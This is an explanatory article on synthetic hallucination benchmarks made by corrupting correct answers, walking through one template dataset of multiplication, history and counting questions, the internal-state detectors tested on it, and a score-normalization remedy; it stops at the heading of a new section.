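# Synthetic hallucination benchmarks made by corrupting correct answers

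## What it means to build a benchmark by corrupting answers

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes text by predicting one fragment after another. Some of what it writes is false, and researchers call this *hallucination*. They have built *detectors*, methods that score how likely an answer is to be a hallucination. Testing a detector requires good and bad answers with reliable labels, and one way to get the bad answers is to create them deliberately.

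The builder starts with a *gold pair*, a question and its correct answer. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) assembled 550 gold pairs for *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, including the question "What is 46 × 53?" with the answer 2438. The builder adds three to get 2441, leaves the sentence around the number unchanged, and labels the new version a hallucination. A defined change like this is called a *corruption*.

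### Two senses of hallucination

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) divides hallucinations into two types. A *factuality* hallucination conflicts with facts about the world or makes a claim that nobody can verify. Their example is a reply that credits Thomas Edison with the first practical telephone. A *faithfulness* hallucination departs from what the user supplied or contradicts itself. If a passage places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa and the model's summary places it in the mountain ranges, the summary is unfaithful to the passage, whether or not its claim is true. Huang and colleagues also count a worked equation that goes from 2*x* = 8 to *x* = 3 as a faithfulness hallucination, because the last step contradicts the one before it.

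The same sentence can be a hallucination in one sense and not in the other. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that receives a passage saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summarization might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while one who works on general question answering might not, because it is true. Liu and colleagues therefore ask the builders of every benchmark to state its *reference world* (what counts as true) and its rule for settling conflicts between sources. An output is then a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false in that world under that rule. This is easy to apply to multiplication, since the reference world for 46 × 53 is arithmetic,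 in which the answer 2441 is false.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) counts output as a hallucination only if it is inconsistent with the model's training data or its input, and treats factual error as a separate problem. Suppose a model's training data stop in September 2023 and someone asks it, late in 2024, where the latest Summer Olympics were held. If it answers Tokyo, it is out of date, but it has not hallucinated by this definition. A corrupted answer like the 2441 fits the definition badly, because no model produced it and there are no training data to compare it with. The benchmark's builder can vouch only that the answer is wrong, so calling it a hallucination assumes that the term covers factual errors.

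Benchmarks also differ on whether a hedged answer counts as a hallucination. In *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, annotators mark a cautious reply as not hallucinated. Yeats and colleagues put "probably" in front of a correct number and count the result as a mild hallucination.

### Testing models and testing detectors

The phrase "hallucination benchmark" covers two kinds of test. Some measure how often a given model hallucinates, as HalluLens does by generating fresh questions, some of them about things that do not exist. Others measure how well a detector identifies hallucinations. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) describes each sample in this second kind of benchmark as a query, a response and a true label. The detector has to decide from the query and the response whether the response contains a hallucination.

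A set of corrupted answers tests detectors. Pairing 46 × 53 with the wrong answer 2441 shows whether a detector catches the error, but it doesn't measure how often any model gets multiplication wrong.

### Where the false answers come from

Builders of detection benchmarks have three sources of false answers:

- **Template corruption.** A fixed rule alters or fills slots in a sentence, as when a short program adds three to 2438.
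- **Model-written corruption.** The builder instructs a language model to write a false answer. HaluEval, a widely used set from 2023, came from asking ChatGPT for answers that sound plausible but are factually incorrect.
- **Natural errors.** The builder collects false or unfaithful answers that a model gave without being asked to.

Many benchmark builders collect natural errors by giving a model questions from existing datasets and keeping its mistakes. Ren and colleagues object that such questions are simpler and more uniform than the ones people really ask, so they used recorded conversations instead. They drew 400 dialogues, each with two queries and two responses, from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations between people and chatbots. Annotators found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 responses, or 31.4%.

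The three sources would produce different wrong answers to the multiplication question. A rule changes the number to 2441 and leaves the rest of the sentence alone. A model told to answer incorrectly might give a wrong product with several lines of persuasive but false working. Collecting natural errors would mean asking models the question until one got it wrong, and a model that multiplies well might never do so.

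### Why builders corrupt answers

The plainest reason to build a benchmark this way is that the labels cost nothing. Human labels are expensive, and annotators often disagree. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, tried to have crowd workers judge whether summaries matched their source articles, but gave up because agreement was too low. They cite earlier work in which the agreement coefficient, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, reached 0.75 only with twelve annotations per example. Ren and colleagues used three trained annotators with a background in computing and still got a coefficient of only 0.591 on whether a response contained any hallucination. By contrast, anyone can check 2441 by subtraction.

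Corruption also lets the builder choose the proportions of correct answers and of each kind of error. Kryściński and colleagues tested their checker on 503 sentences from real summarization systems. *Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summaries Using Entity Retrieval* (2022), which reused the set, counts only 62 of them as inconsistent with the source, so a checker that approved every sentence would be right 88% of the time. In the artificial data that Kryściński and colleagues generated for training, 50.2% of the examples were inconsistent. Das, Saha and Srihari (2023), in *Diving Deep into Modes of Fact Hallucinations in Dialogue Systems*, mixed their corrupted replies in several ways, including a balanced mix and one that imitated how often each kind of error had appeared in a real system's output.

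For research on what detectors respond to, the more important benefit is control over how true and false answers differ. A natural false answer tends to differ from a true one in many ways at once. It may be longer, vaguer, on a harder subject or in a different tone. A detector could respond to any of these differences and appear to track truth. If 2438 is changed to 2441 in "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438", any change in the detector's score must come from the number, because nothing else is different. For this reason, Yeats and colleagues built their dataset to vary correctness, verbal confidence, relevance, coherence and completeness separately.

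Every corrupted answer is paired with the correct answer it was made from. Collections of natural model output seldom include such pairs. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) criticizes three well-known sets of real model outputs, FActScore, RAGTruth and FaithBench, for lacking paired, controlled examples. With pairs, one can compare the scores of a correct and a corrupted answer to the same question, so that the question's difficulty is not mistaken for a sign that the answer is false.

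### Reading a detector's score

Most detectors return a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which an answer is flagged as a hallucination. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots, for every possible threshold, the share of hallucinations that the detector flags against the share of correct answers that it flags by mistake. The area under the curve is the probability that the detector scores a random hallucination higher than a random correct answer. *Bayes’ theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values*, a guide for clinical laboratories, gives the same definition for positive and negative cases in diagnosis.

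Take three gold pairs and add three to each answer. Suppose an imaginary detector assigns these scores, where higher means more suspect:

| Question | Correct answer | Score | Corrupted answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 × 53 | 2438 | 0.2 | 2441 | 0.3 |
| 41 × 57 | 2337 | 0.4 | 2340 | 0.6 |
| 48 × 52 | 2496 | 0.5 | 2499 | 0.9 |

Three corrupted answers against three correct ones make nine comparisons. The 0.9 beats all three correct scores, and so does the 0.6. The 0.3 beats only the 0.2. That is seven wins out of nine, an AUROC of about 0.78. (A tie would count as half a win.)

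Each corrupted answer in the table scores higher than the correct answer it was made from, but the AUROC is still below 1 because it pools all the questions. The corrupted answer 2441 scores 0.3, which is higher than the 0.2 for 2438 but lower than the scores of the correct answers to the other two questions. A detector in use would also have to pool the questions, and a threshold that suits one may not suit another. A threshold of 0.25 would flag all three corrupted answers but also two correct ones, while a threshold of 0.55 would flag no correct answers but miss 2441.

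Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that the score carries information but tends to rank hallucinations below correct answers. If the imaginary detector's scores all changed sign, the hallucination would score higher in only two of the nine comparisons, for an AUROC of 0.22. At 0, every hallucination scores below every correct answer. *Four overlooked errors in ROC analysis* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) treats a value below 0.5 for a medical test as a sign that the test's direction was set incorrectly. Reversing the direction corrects this, and in the example it turns 0.22 back into 0.78.

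Reversing a hallucination detector's score does not always help, because the score may rise for one kind of error and fall for another. On the multiplication questions, one of the detectors that Yeats and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.92 for badly wrong numbers and 0.00 for replies that repeat themselves with contradictory answers. Reversing its score would raise the second figure to 1.00 but lower the first to 0.08.

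### Running a model over text it did not write

Some detectors examine only the text of an answer. Others, including those in the Yeats study, use measurements from inside the model. A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers called the token's *hidden state*. *Attention* moves information between tokens. For each token, it sets weights on that token and the ones before it, and these weights determine how much each contributes to the next hidden state. The table of all the weights is an *attention map*. Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, the model Yeats and colleagues used, has 32 layers, so even a one-line answer yields a lot of data.

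A model normally produces these quantities while it writes. To obtain them for a corrupted answer, the experimenter uses *teacher forcing*, which means feeding the model the question and the finished answer and recording its internal states at each token. The name comes from a training method in which the correct sequence, rather than the model's own guesses, serves as the input for each next step. In the example, Llama processes the sentence ending in 2441 even though it might have written 2438 on its own. Because the model attends only to the current and earlier tokens, the recordings for the twin sentences are the same until the numbers diverge, and any later difference comes from the changed digits.

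Yeats and colleagues reason that the model has no "awareness" that somebody else wrote the answer, and they take the recorded states as a reasonable surrogate for the states behind a natural error. Their experiment does not test this assumption.

### A short history

Rule-based corruption came into this field through summarization. Kryściński and colleagues examined the errors of the summarizers of the time and found mostly wrong names, numbers and pronouns, and less often wrong negations. They wrote a rule-based program to reproduce these errors. It took single sentences from news articles and swapped a name for another in the same article, a number for another number or a pronoun for another pronoun, or it added or removed a "not". The correct examples were original sentences and paraphrases made by translating sentences into another language and back. The program also duplicated or deleted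 words at random throughout the training examples to make the checker robust to clumsy machine prose. They used the resulting 1,003,355 examples to train a checker called FactCC. On 503 real summary sentences, FactCC reached 74% accuracy, with both classes weighted equally. The same underlying model reached about 52% when trained on existing datasets for textual inference and fact-checking.

In that study, the checker was trained on corrupted sentences and tested on natural output. Most of FactCC's mistakes in the test involved lapses of common sense in the summaries, which people spot easily but which are hard to write as transformation rules. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021), a survey, called this a bottleneck of the method.

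Researchers soon began using corrupted text in test sets too. The 2022 study of error correction in summaries evaluated its system on 3,000 artificial examples alongside the real ones, because the right correction for an artificial error is known exactly. In dialogue research, Dziri and colleagues had made false replies by swapping entities. Das and colleagues extended the idea to eight categories of error, replacing an entity with one closely related to it or one as unlike it as possible. One of their milder corruptions replaces a film's title with the name of its director. From 2023, with HaluEval and its successors, many builders used language models, which could write fluent false answers in bulk. Yeats and colleagues returned to a template, much more rigid than FactCC's, because they wanted to know which property of an answer changes a detector's score.

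## Five kinds of error from one template

Every reply in the dataset of Yeats and colleagues comes from one sentence pattern:

> The answer to '{response question}' is {confidence modifier} {answer + offset}.

A separate slot, the *prompt question*, holds the user's question. In a gold pair, the prompt question matches the response question, the confidence modifier is empty and the offset is 0. To make a hallucination, the builder changes one of these slots, repeats the sentence or cuts it short. Because the question has two slots, the builder can change what the user asked without changing the reply.

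The following table shows the multiplication example in its correct form and with the mildest version of each corruption.

| Form | Change | Question | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | None | What is 46 × 53? | The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438. |
| Incorrectness | Offset of 3 | What is 46 × 53? | The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2441. |
| Under-confidence | Modifier "probably" | What is 46 × 53? | The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is probably 2438. |
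| Irrelevance | Different prompt question | What is 46 × 51? | The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438. |
| Incoherence | Sentence repeated, with an offset the first time | What is 46 × 53? | The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2441. The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438. |
| Incompleteness | Early end | What is 46 × 53? | The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is |

An irrelevant reply is word for word the same as the correct one. Only the question before it has changed.

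### The 550 gold pairs

All the answers are whole numbers, so an offset can corrupt any of them. The questions come from three domains:

- **Multiplication (400 pairs).** Both factors run from 40 to 59. That gives twenty values for each, and the 400 questions fill the whole grid. The grid includes both 46 × 53 and 53 × 46, so there are only 210 different pairs of factors.
- **History (70 pairs).** Each question asks for the year of a famous event. The events come from three regions of the world, in sets of ten that each cover a particular period.
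- **Counting (80 pairs).** Each question asks how often a word appears in a sequence. Eight words, each repeated between 3 and 12 times, make the 80 questions.

In slides for an April 2026 talk, Yeats and colleagues give the wording of the other two kinds of question. One asks, "What is the year in which 'Battle of Saratoga' (Revolutionary War) occurred?" (1777). The other asks how many times the word "torch" appears in "torch torch torch". A model has to recall the year of the battle, but it can answer the second question just by reading it.

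Multiplication makes up 73% of the gold pairs, so its results would dominate any test on the full set. Yeats and colleagues use a smaller set of 225 pairs, called "all", for tests across domains. It contains 75 multiplication pairs and every history and counting pair.

### Three levels of each error

Yeats and colleagues grade each type of corruption from 1 (mild) to 3 (severe). Five types at three levels allow fifteen kinds of corrupted answer per gold pair, so one of each kind for every pair would make 8,250 corrupted answers.

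| Type | Domain | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness: amount added or subtracted | Multiplication | 1 to 9 | 10 to 99 | 100 to 999 |
| | History | 1 to 5 years | 6 to 20 years | 21 to 50 years |
| | Counting | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Under-confidence: word before the number | All three | "probably" | "maybe" | "not" |
| Irrelevance: question put in place of the original | Multiplication | Second factor differs by less than 5 | Second factor differs by more than 5 and less than 20 | Question from another domain |
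| | History | Event from the same period and region | Event from a different period | Question from another domain |
| | Counting | Same word, count differs by 3 or less | Same word, count differs by more than 3 | Question from another domain |
| Incoherence: number of statements, of which only the last is correct | All three | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Incompleteness: share of the reply kept | All three | 90% | 80% | 70% |

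Each wrong number is made by adding or subtracting a random integer from the range for its level. At level 2 the answer 2438 might become 2485, and at level 3 it might become 2126. At level 3 of irrelevance, a user could ask for the year of the Battle of Saratoga and receive the product of 46 and 53.

Anyone rebuilding the set would have to decide some details themselves. The ranges for irrelevant multiplication questions skip a difference of exactly 5. Yeats and colleagues also don't specify whether the percentages for incomplete replies refer to words, characters or tokens. The example reply has ten words if "×" counts as one. Even the smallest cut, which keeps 90% of the words, removes the answer, 2438. Keeping 80% also removes the "is" before it, and keeping 70% ends the reply inside the quoted question.

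The word "not" is an odd choice for the top level of under-confidence, because "The answer is not 2438" is false and expresses no doubt, unlike the cautious but true "The answer is probably 2438".

### Which of the five are hallucinations?

A wrong number is a hallucination by almost any definition, except narrow ones such as that of Bang and colleagues, which depends on a model's training data. It is a *factual contradiction* in the taxonomy of Huang and colleagues. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) divides hallucinations more finely, into eleven types, and a wrong year would fall under its *factual recall error*. A wrong count is also a faithfulness error, because the reply contradicts the sequence of words the user supplied.

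Repeated, contradictory replies also count as hallucinations under both narrow and broad definitions. Huang and colleagues list *logical inconsistency* as a kind of faithfulness hallucination, and *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), another survey, applies the term to any response with contradictory statements, whether or not its facts are right. Every incoherent reply in this dataset also contains at least one wrong number, but its final answer is correct, so a reader who checks only that answer will miss the error.

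The irrelevant reply counts as a hallucination only if the word covers failures to do what the user asked, not just false claims. Huang and colleagues include such failures under the name *instruction inconsistency*. In their example, a user asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?" and the model replies that the capital of France is Paris. That reply and the statement that 46 × 53 is 2438 are both true, but neither is what the user wanted. Xu and colleagues have a similar category for output that misses a requirement of the task, such as its subject or length. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) cites a definition broad enough to include any irrelevant output.

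An incomplete reply is harder to classify. Xu and colleagues list *information omission* as a type of hallucination, but they apply it to tasks that require a full account of a supplied text, such as paraphrasing. The reply "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is" leaves out the answer and makes no claim that could be false. It would fall under their category for unmet requirements, but in ordinary language it is an unfinished sentence.

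Neither Huang and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues have a category for a correct answer with a hedge. Cossio lists overconfidence, the opposite problem, among the causes of hallucination. "Probably 2438" is therefore the weakest candidate for a hallucination among the five. The level 3 version, "not 2438", is a plain factual error and belongs with the wrong numbers.

Yeats and colleagues use the term "hallucination" more cautiously in their 2026 slides than in the original paper. In the paper, they call all five types hallucinations. In the slides, they describe everything except factual error as "other types of misbehaviors", and they list hallucination and failure to follow instructions as separate ways a system can go wrong. The newer wording fits the dataset better, because a detector that ignores "probably" has not necessarily missed a hallucination.

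### Recording the model's internal states

To test detectors on these examples, Yeats and colleagues used teacher forcing to record the hidden states and attention maps at all 32 layers of Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. They did not ask Llama to answer the questions, so the experiment does not measure which products or dates the model can recall correctly.

Each hidden state in this model is a vector of 4,096 numbers. For a question and reply totaling 40 tokens, the hidden states alone contain about 5.2 million numbers across the model's 32 layers. Each detector in the study reduces the data at each layer to a single score, so every example gets 32 scores per detector. None of the detectors needs training or looks up the right answer.

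Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Check*, introduced two of the three statistics, the *hidden score* and the *attention score*. They wanted to judge single responses quickly. On an older Llama model with 32 layers, computing the attention score at every layer took 0.22 seconds per response, and the hidden score took 2.72 seconds. They too used teacher forcing, which let them score text from models whose internal states they could not access, such as GPT-4. Yeats and colleagues added the third, *matrix entropy*, which researchers had used to study what models represent but not specifically to detect hallucinations.

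### Hidden score and matrix entropy

Both statistics measure how spread out the token vectors are at a given layer. For a text of *m* tokens, the hidden states form the rows of a matrix **H**, and the *Gram matrix* is **G** = **HH**ᵀ. Each entry of **G** is the dot product of two token vectors, which is large when the vectors are long and point in similar directions. The *eigenvalues* of **G**, written *λ*₁ to *λ*ₘ, measure how far the token vectors extend along each of *m* perpendicular directions.

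The hidden score is the average logarithm of the eigenvalues:

*HS* = (1/*m*) log det **G** = (1/*m*) (log *λ*₁ + log *λ*₂ + … + log *λ*ₘ)

The determinant, det **G**, is the squared volume of the slanted box whose edges are the token vectors. Long vectors that point in different directions enclose a large volume and give a high score.

Matrix entropy first divides each eigenvalue by the total of all of them, so that they become shares that add up to 1. It then measures how evenly the total is divided:

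*ME* = −(*q*₁ log *q*₁ + *q*₂ log *q*₂ + … + *q*ₘ log *q*ₘ), where *q*ᵢ = *λ*ᵢ / (*λ*₁ + … + *λ*ₘ)

If the vectors lie mostly along one direction, a single share is close to 1 and the entropy is close to 0. Two made-up tokens with two numbers each show how the statistics differ (the logarithms are natural ones):

| Token vectors | Eigenvalues of **G** | Hidden score | Matrix entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
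| (2, 0) and (0, 2) | 4 and 4 | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| (2, 0) and (1.6, 1.2) | 7.2 and 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| (4, 0) and (3.2, 2.4) | 28.8 and 3.2 | 2.26 | 0.33 |

The vectors in the second row are as long as those in the first but point in more similar directions, and both statistics are lower. The vectors in the third row point the same way as in the second but are twice as long. This raises the hidden score but doesn't change the matrix entropy, because doubling the vectors leaves the shares unchanged.

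Matrix entropy also depends on text length in a way that the hidden score does not. Its maximum is log *m*, which is 2.3 for ten tokens and 3.7 for forty, and the formula does not divide by *m* to offset this. A longer reply can therefore have a higher matrix entropy simply because it has more tokens, which matters for the two corruptions that repeat the sentence or cut it short.

*Layer by Layer* (2025), from which Yeats and colleagues took matrix entropy, defines a whole family of such measures with an adjustable parameter *α*:

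*S*_α = (1/(1 − *α*)) log (*q*₁^α + *q*₂^α + … + *q*ₘ^α)

The formula in the Yeats study is the limit as *α* approaches 1. A footnote there mistakenly calls the case *α* = 2 "von Neumann entropy". Both *Layer by Layer* and *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) use that name for the limit at 1 and call the case *α* = 2 "collision entropy". The mistake does not affect the formula Yeats and colleagues print for their scores.

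### Attention score

The attention score uses the attention maps. A layer computes several maps in parallel, one for each of its *attention heads*. In each map, the diagonal entry *A*(*j*, *j*) is the weight that token *j* places on itself. With *n* heads and *m* tokens, the score is the average logarithm of these weights:

*AS* = (1/*mn*) Σₕ Σⱼ log *A*ₕ(*j*, *j*)

*h* runs over the heads and *j* over the tokens. The formula is another average log-determinant. Since a token cannot attend to later ones, every entry above the matrix's diagonal is zero, and the determinant is the product of the diagonal entries. The attention score therefore takes much less computation than the hidden score.

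Sriramanan and colleagues illustrate it with two versions of an article about a television documentary, *The Ballad of Big Al*. In the false version, the title is "The Song of Big Al". The average log weight over the title's tokens was −5.42 in the false version (a typical self-weight of about 0.44%) and −5.85 in the true one (about 0.29%). The difference was larger where the Discovery Channel is replaced by the National Geographic Channel, with −5.83 in the false version and −6.60 in the true one.

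Both teams treat a higher attention score as a sign of hallucination. It is not obvious why an error would make tokens attend more to themselves. By contrast, *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) interprets strong self-attention as a sign that the model is building coherently on its earlier reasoning, and weak self-attention as a possible sign of hallucination.

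Dividing by *m* does not make the attention score independent of length either. Each token's attention weights must add up to 1, and later tokens have to divide that total among more predecessors. If every token spread its attention evenly, the *j*-th token would give itself a weight of 1/*j*. The score would then be −1.5 for a ten-token text and −2.8 for a forty-token one, regardless of content. Real attention is uneven, but the example shows how a longer reply could score lower without being any less true.

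Averaging over the text also dilutes the effect of a small error. When 2438 becomes 2441, only the last few terms of the sum can differ. Sriramanan and colleagues recognized this problem in another family of their scores, based on the model's predicted probabilities for each token, and added a version that scores short overlapping windows of text and keeps the highest value. The attention score has no such correction.

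### Best layers and missing levels

For each detector, domain and type of error, Yeats and colleagues computed an AUROC at every one of the 32 layers and reported the highest. They disclose this, and Sriramanan and colleagues had reported their results the same way. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) also summarizes each model by its peak layer and peak AUROC. Choosing the best layer on the same examples used to measure performance biases the result upward.

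If a statistic carried no information about whether an answer was correct, its AUROC at any single layer would still vary around 0.5 by chance. With 80 correct and 80 corrupted answers, as in the counting domain, the standard deviation would be roughly 0.05, and the best of 32 independent attempts would average about 0.59. The actual bias from choosing the best layer is probably smaller, because neighbouring layers give similar scores and each corrupted answer shares most of its text with a correct one. On wrong counts, the best AUROC of the hidden score was only 0.51 to 0.53, depending on the level, so chance cannot have added much there. Several results for wrong numbers in the combined set are harder to interpret because they fall in the high 0.50s.

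Reporting the highest AUROC over all layers also makes very low figures more convincing. On contradictory multiplication replies, the hidden score's highest AUROC was 0.00, so no layer did better.

The best layer also changes with the type of error. On the combined set, the hidden score did best on wrong numbers at layer 30, on answers with "not" at layer 14, on irrelevant replies at layer 0 (the first layer) and on incomplete ones at layer 12. A row of results for "the hidden score" therefore describes several detectors that use different layers. In practice, a user would have to choose a layer without knowing which type of error to expect.

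The usual remedy is to choose the layer on one set of examples and measure performance on another. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* does this with the same two statistics from *LLM-Check*, selecting the layer and the threshold on a validation set before testing. This need not take many examples, since Sriramanan and colleagues found that 5, 20 or 50 pairs showed much the same pattern across layers as their full dataset. But a layer that works well on one dataset may not work well on another. Sriramanan and colleagues recommended layers 19 to 23 for the attention score on a 32-layer model. None of the best layers that Yeats and colleagues list for wrong numbers falls in that range, although they used a newer Llama model and much shorter texts.

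The other limit is that Yeats and colleagues give AUROCs at all three levels only for wrong numbers, and only at level 3 for the other four types. Their under-confidence figures therefore come entirely from replies with "not", and they publish no AUROC for "probably" or "maybe". Their irrelevance figures use only questions from another domain, so there is no result for a reply about 46 × 53 to someone who asked about 46 × 51. The incoherence figures are for replies with four statements, and the incompleteness figures are for replies that lose 30% of their length.

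## Wrong numbers made by adding an offset

Adding an offset is the purest of the five corruptions, because only the digits of the answer change.

### Scores in each domain

The offsets grow from level 1 to level 3, over ranges that differ by domain. Yeats and colleagues report these AUROCs, each from the best of Llama's 32 layers:

| Domain | Statistic | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
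| Multiplication | Hidden score | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| | Matrix entropy | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| | Attention score | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| History | Hidden score | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| | Matrix entropy | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| | Attention score | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Counting | Hidden score | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| | Matrix entropy | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| | Attention score | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
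| All three combined | Hidden score | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| | Matrix entropy | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| | Attention score | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

Wrong products are the easiest to detect, and the hidden score detects them best. For wrong years, the attention score does best from level 2 onward. Two of the three statistics perform close to chance on wrong counts, which is surprising because the counting question contains everything needed to check the answer.

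Yeats and colleagues also found that the best layer depends more on the domain than on the statistic. The best layer for multiplication is 30 or 31, next to the model's output. They put the best layer for history and counting near the middle of the network, at layers 14 to 16. The attention score fits this pattern, but the other two statistics are less regular. For example, matrix entropy does best on counting at layer 30.

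### Why combining the domains hurts

The hidden score reaches 0.92 on badly wrong products but 0.57 on the combined set. Yeats and colleagues attribute the drop to *domain shift*, since each statistic differs more between multiplication, history and counting than between right and wrong answers within any of them.

A detector could give correct answers a score of 1 in multiplication, 2 in history and 3 in counting, and add 0.1 whenever the answer is wrong. It would separate right from wrong perfectly within each domain, for an AUROC of 1. In a combined set, a wrong multiplication answer scores 1.1, which is higher than correct multiplication answers but lower than correct history and counting answers. A wrong history answer scores higher than correct multiplication and history answers, and a wrong counting answer scores higher than all correct answers. With equal numbers from each domain,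 the wrong answer scores higher in six of every nine comparisons with a correct one, so the AUROC falls to 0.67.

The same reasoning nearly reproduces the real figures. With 75, 70 and 80 pairs from the three domains, about two thirds of all comparisons set a wrong answer from one domain against a correct answer from another. If the domain alone decides those comparisons, the detector wins half of them. The other third follow the AUROCs of the separate domains. For the hidden score at level 3, this gives

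0.333 + (0.111 × 0.92) + (0.097 × 0.69) + (0.126 × 0.53) = 0.57

which is the figure that Yeats and colleagues measured. The same sum gives 0.56 for matrix entropy and 0.58 for the attention score, against measured values of 0.56 and 0.60. The check is rough, since the figures come from different layers, but it suggests that the statistics lost nothing on the individual questions. They failed because a single threshold had to serve all three kinds.

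Domain shift degrades the attention score least. Yeats and colleagues guess that this is because each token's attention weights must add up to 1, which keeps them on a common scale. Hidden states have no such limit, and the two statistics computed from them vary much more across counting questions than across multiplication questions. Text length probably contributes to this variation, because some counting questions are much longer than others and the reply quotes them in full.

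### Comparing an answer with its neighbours

Yeats and colleagues propose a remedy called *perturbation normalization*. Instead of comparing an answer's score with those of other questions, it compares the score with those of nearby answers to the same question:

1. Find the tokens that hold the answer. The template makes this easy. For ordinary prose, Yeats and colleagues suggest using a second language model.
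2. Make six copies of the reply, adding −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5 to its answer.
3. Run the original and the six copies through Llama and compute the statistic for each.
4. Subtract the mean of the six copies' scores from the original's score, and divide by their standard deviation.

In symbols, the normalized score is

*f** = (*f* − *μ*) / *σ*

where *f* is the statistic for the reply under test, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation over its six neighbours. This is a *z-score*, the usual measure of how far a value lies from the average of a group. A correct answer should score well below its neighbours, all of which are wrong. A wrong answer should look much like the wrong answers around it.

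The following example uses made-up scores of 5.0 for the correct product and 5.5 to 5.7 for wrong ones:

| Answer under test | Score | Scores of the neighbours, from −5 to +5 | Mean | Standard deviation | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2438 (correct) | 5.0 | 5.5, 5.6, 5.7, 5.5, 5.6, 5.7 | 5.6 | 0.08 | −7.3 |
| 2441 (offset 3) | 5.6 | 5.6, 5.5, 5.6, 5.5, 5.7, 5.7 | 5.6 | 0.08 | 0 |
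| 2440 (offset 2) | 5.6 | 5.7, 5.0, 5.5, 5.6, 5.5, 5.7 | 5.5 | 0.24 | 0.42 |

If every score in another domain were 10 points higher, the subtraction would cancel the difference. If every score were twice as large, the division would cancel the scaling. The normalized scores can therefore share one threshold.

On level 1 errors in the combined set, normalization raised the AUROC of both the hidden score and matrix entropy to 0.96, and that of the attention score to 0.89. These are gains of 34 to 41 points, but normalization requires seven passes through the model instead of one.

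The gain also shows that Llama's hidden states differ between right and wrong counts, despite the poor results on counting. Counting supplies more than a third of the combined set, so if the normalized hidden score were still at chance there, its AUROC on the whole set could not exceed 0.94, even if it got every other comparison right. In the raw score, variation between questions obscured the difference between right and wrong counts.

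### The remedy repeats the corruption

The benchmark makes wrong answers by adding a small number to the correct answer, and the remedy makes neighbours in the same way, so the correct answer is often one of the neighbours. This happens whenever the size of the offset is 1, 2 or 5. In the last row of the example, the wrong answer is 2440, and subtracting 2 gives the correct answer, 2438.

At level 1, the correct answer is among the wrong number's neighbours for 6 of the 18 possible offsets in multiplication, 6 of the 10 in history and both offsets in counting. If every offset in a range is equally likely, this is true of about 65% of the level 1 errors in the combined set. The 0.96 result is for level 1.

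The overlap probably helps the detector. When all six neighbours are wrong, the normalized score of a wrong answer scatters around zero and, with so few neighbours, is sometimes quite low by chance. A correct neighbour with an unusually low score lowers the mean and increases the standard deviation. The wrong answer's normalized score is then a little above zero, almost regardless of how much the scores of right and wrong answers differ, so fewer wrong answers fall in the range of the correct ones.

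But the overlap cannot explain the whole improvement. At levels 2 and 3, the offsets in multiplication and history are too large for any neighbour to be correct, and Yeats and colleagues' plots still show the normalized hidden score separating right answers from wrong ones in the later layers. Yeats and colleagues give no normalized AUROCs for those levels. Recomputing the level 1 AUROC without offsets of 1, 2 and 5 would show how much the overlap contributes, though it would remove all the counting questions.

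The method has a related problem with correct answers. When the correct answer is a product or year, all six neighbours are possible level 1 errors, so the method compares the answer with examples of the corruption it has to detect. In counting questions, some neighbours are absurd. For example, subtracting 5 from a count of 3 gives −2, and the model may treat a reply saying that "torch" appears −2 times as odd for reasons that have little to do with the correct count. If zero is also treated as absurd, this affects the 24 counting questions whose answer is 3, 4 or 5.

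A bigger concern is that the method may miss a model's own mistakes. It effectively checks whether the statistic dips at the number in the reply. Llama may well be able to work out 46 × 53, in which case the dip is at 2438 and the planted answer, 2441, is to one side of it. But when Llama gets a product wrong, the dip could be at its own wrong answer, and the method would then accept the error as correct. Yeats and colleagues did not test the method on answers Llama generated itself.

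### A clue in the last digit

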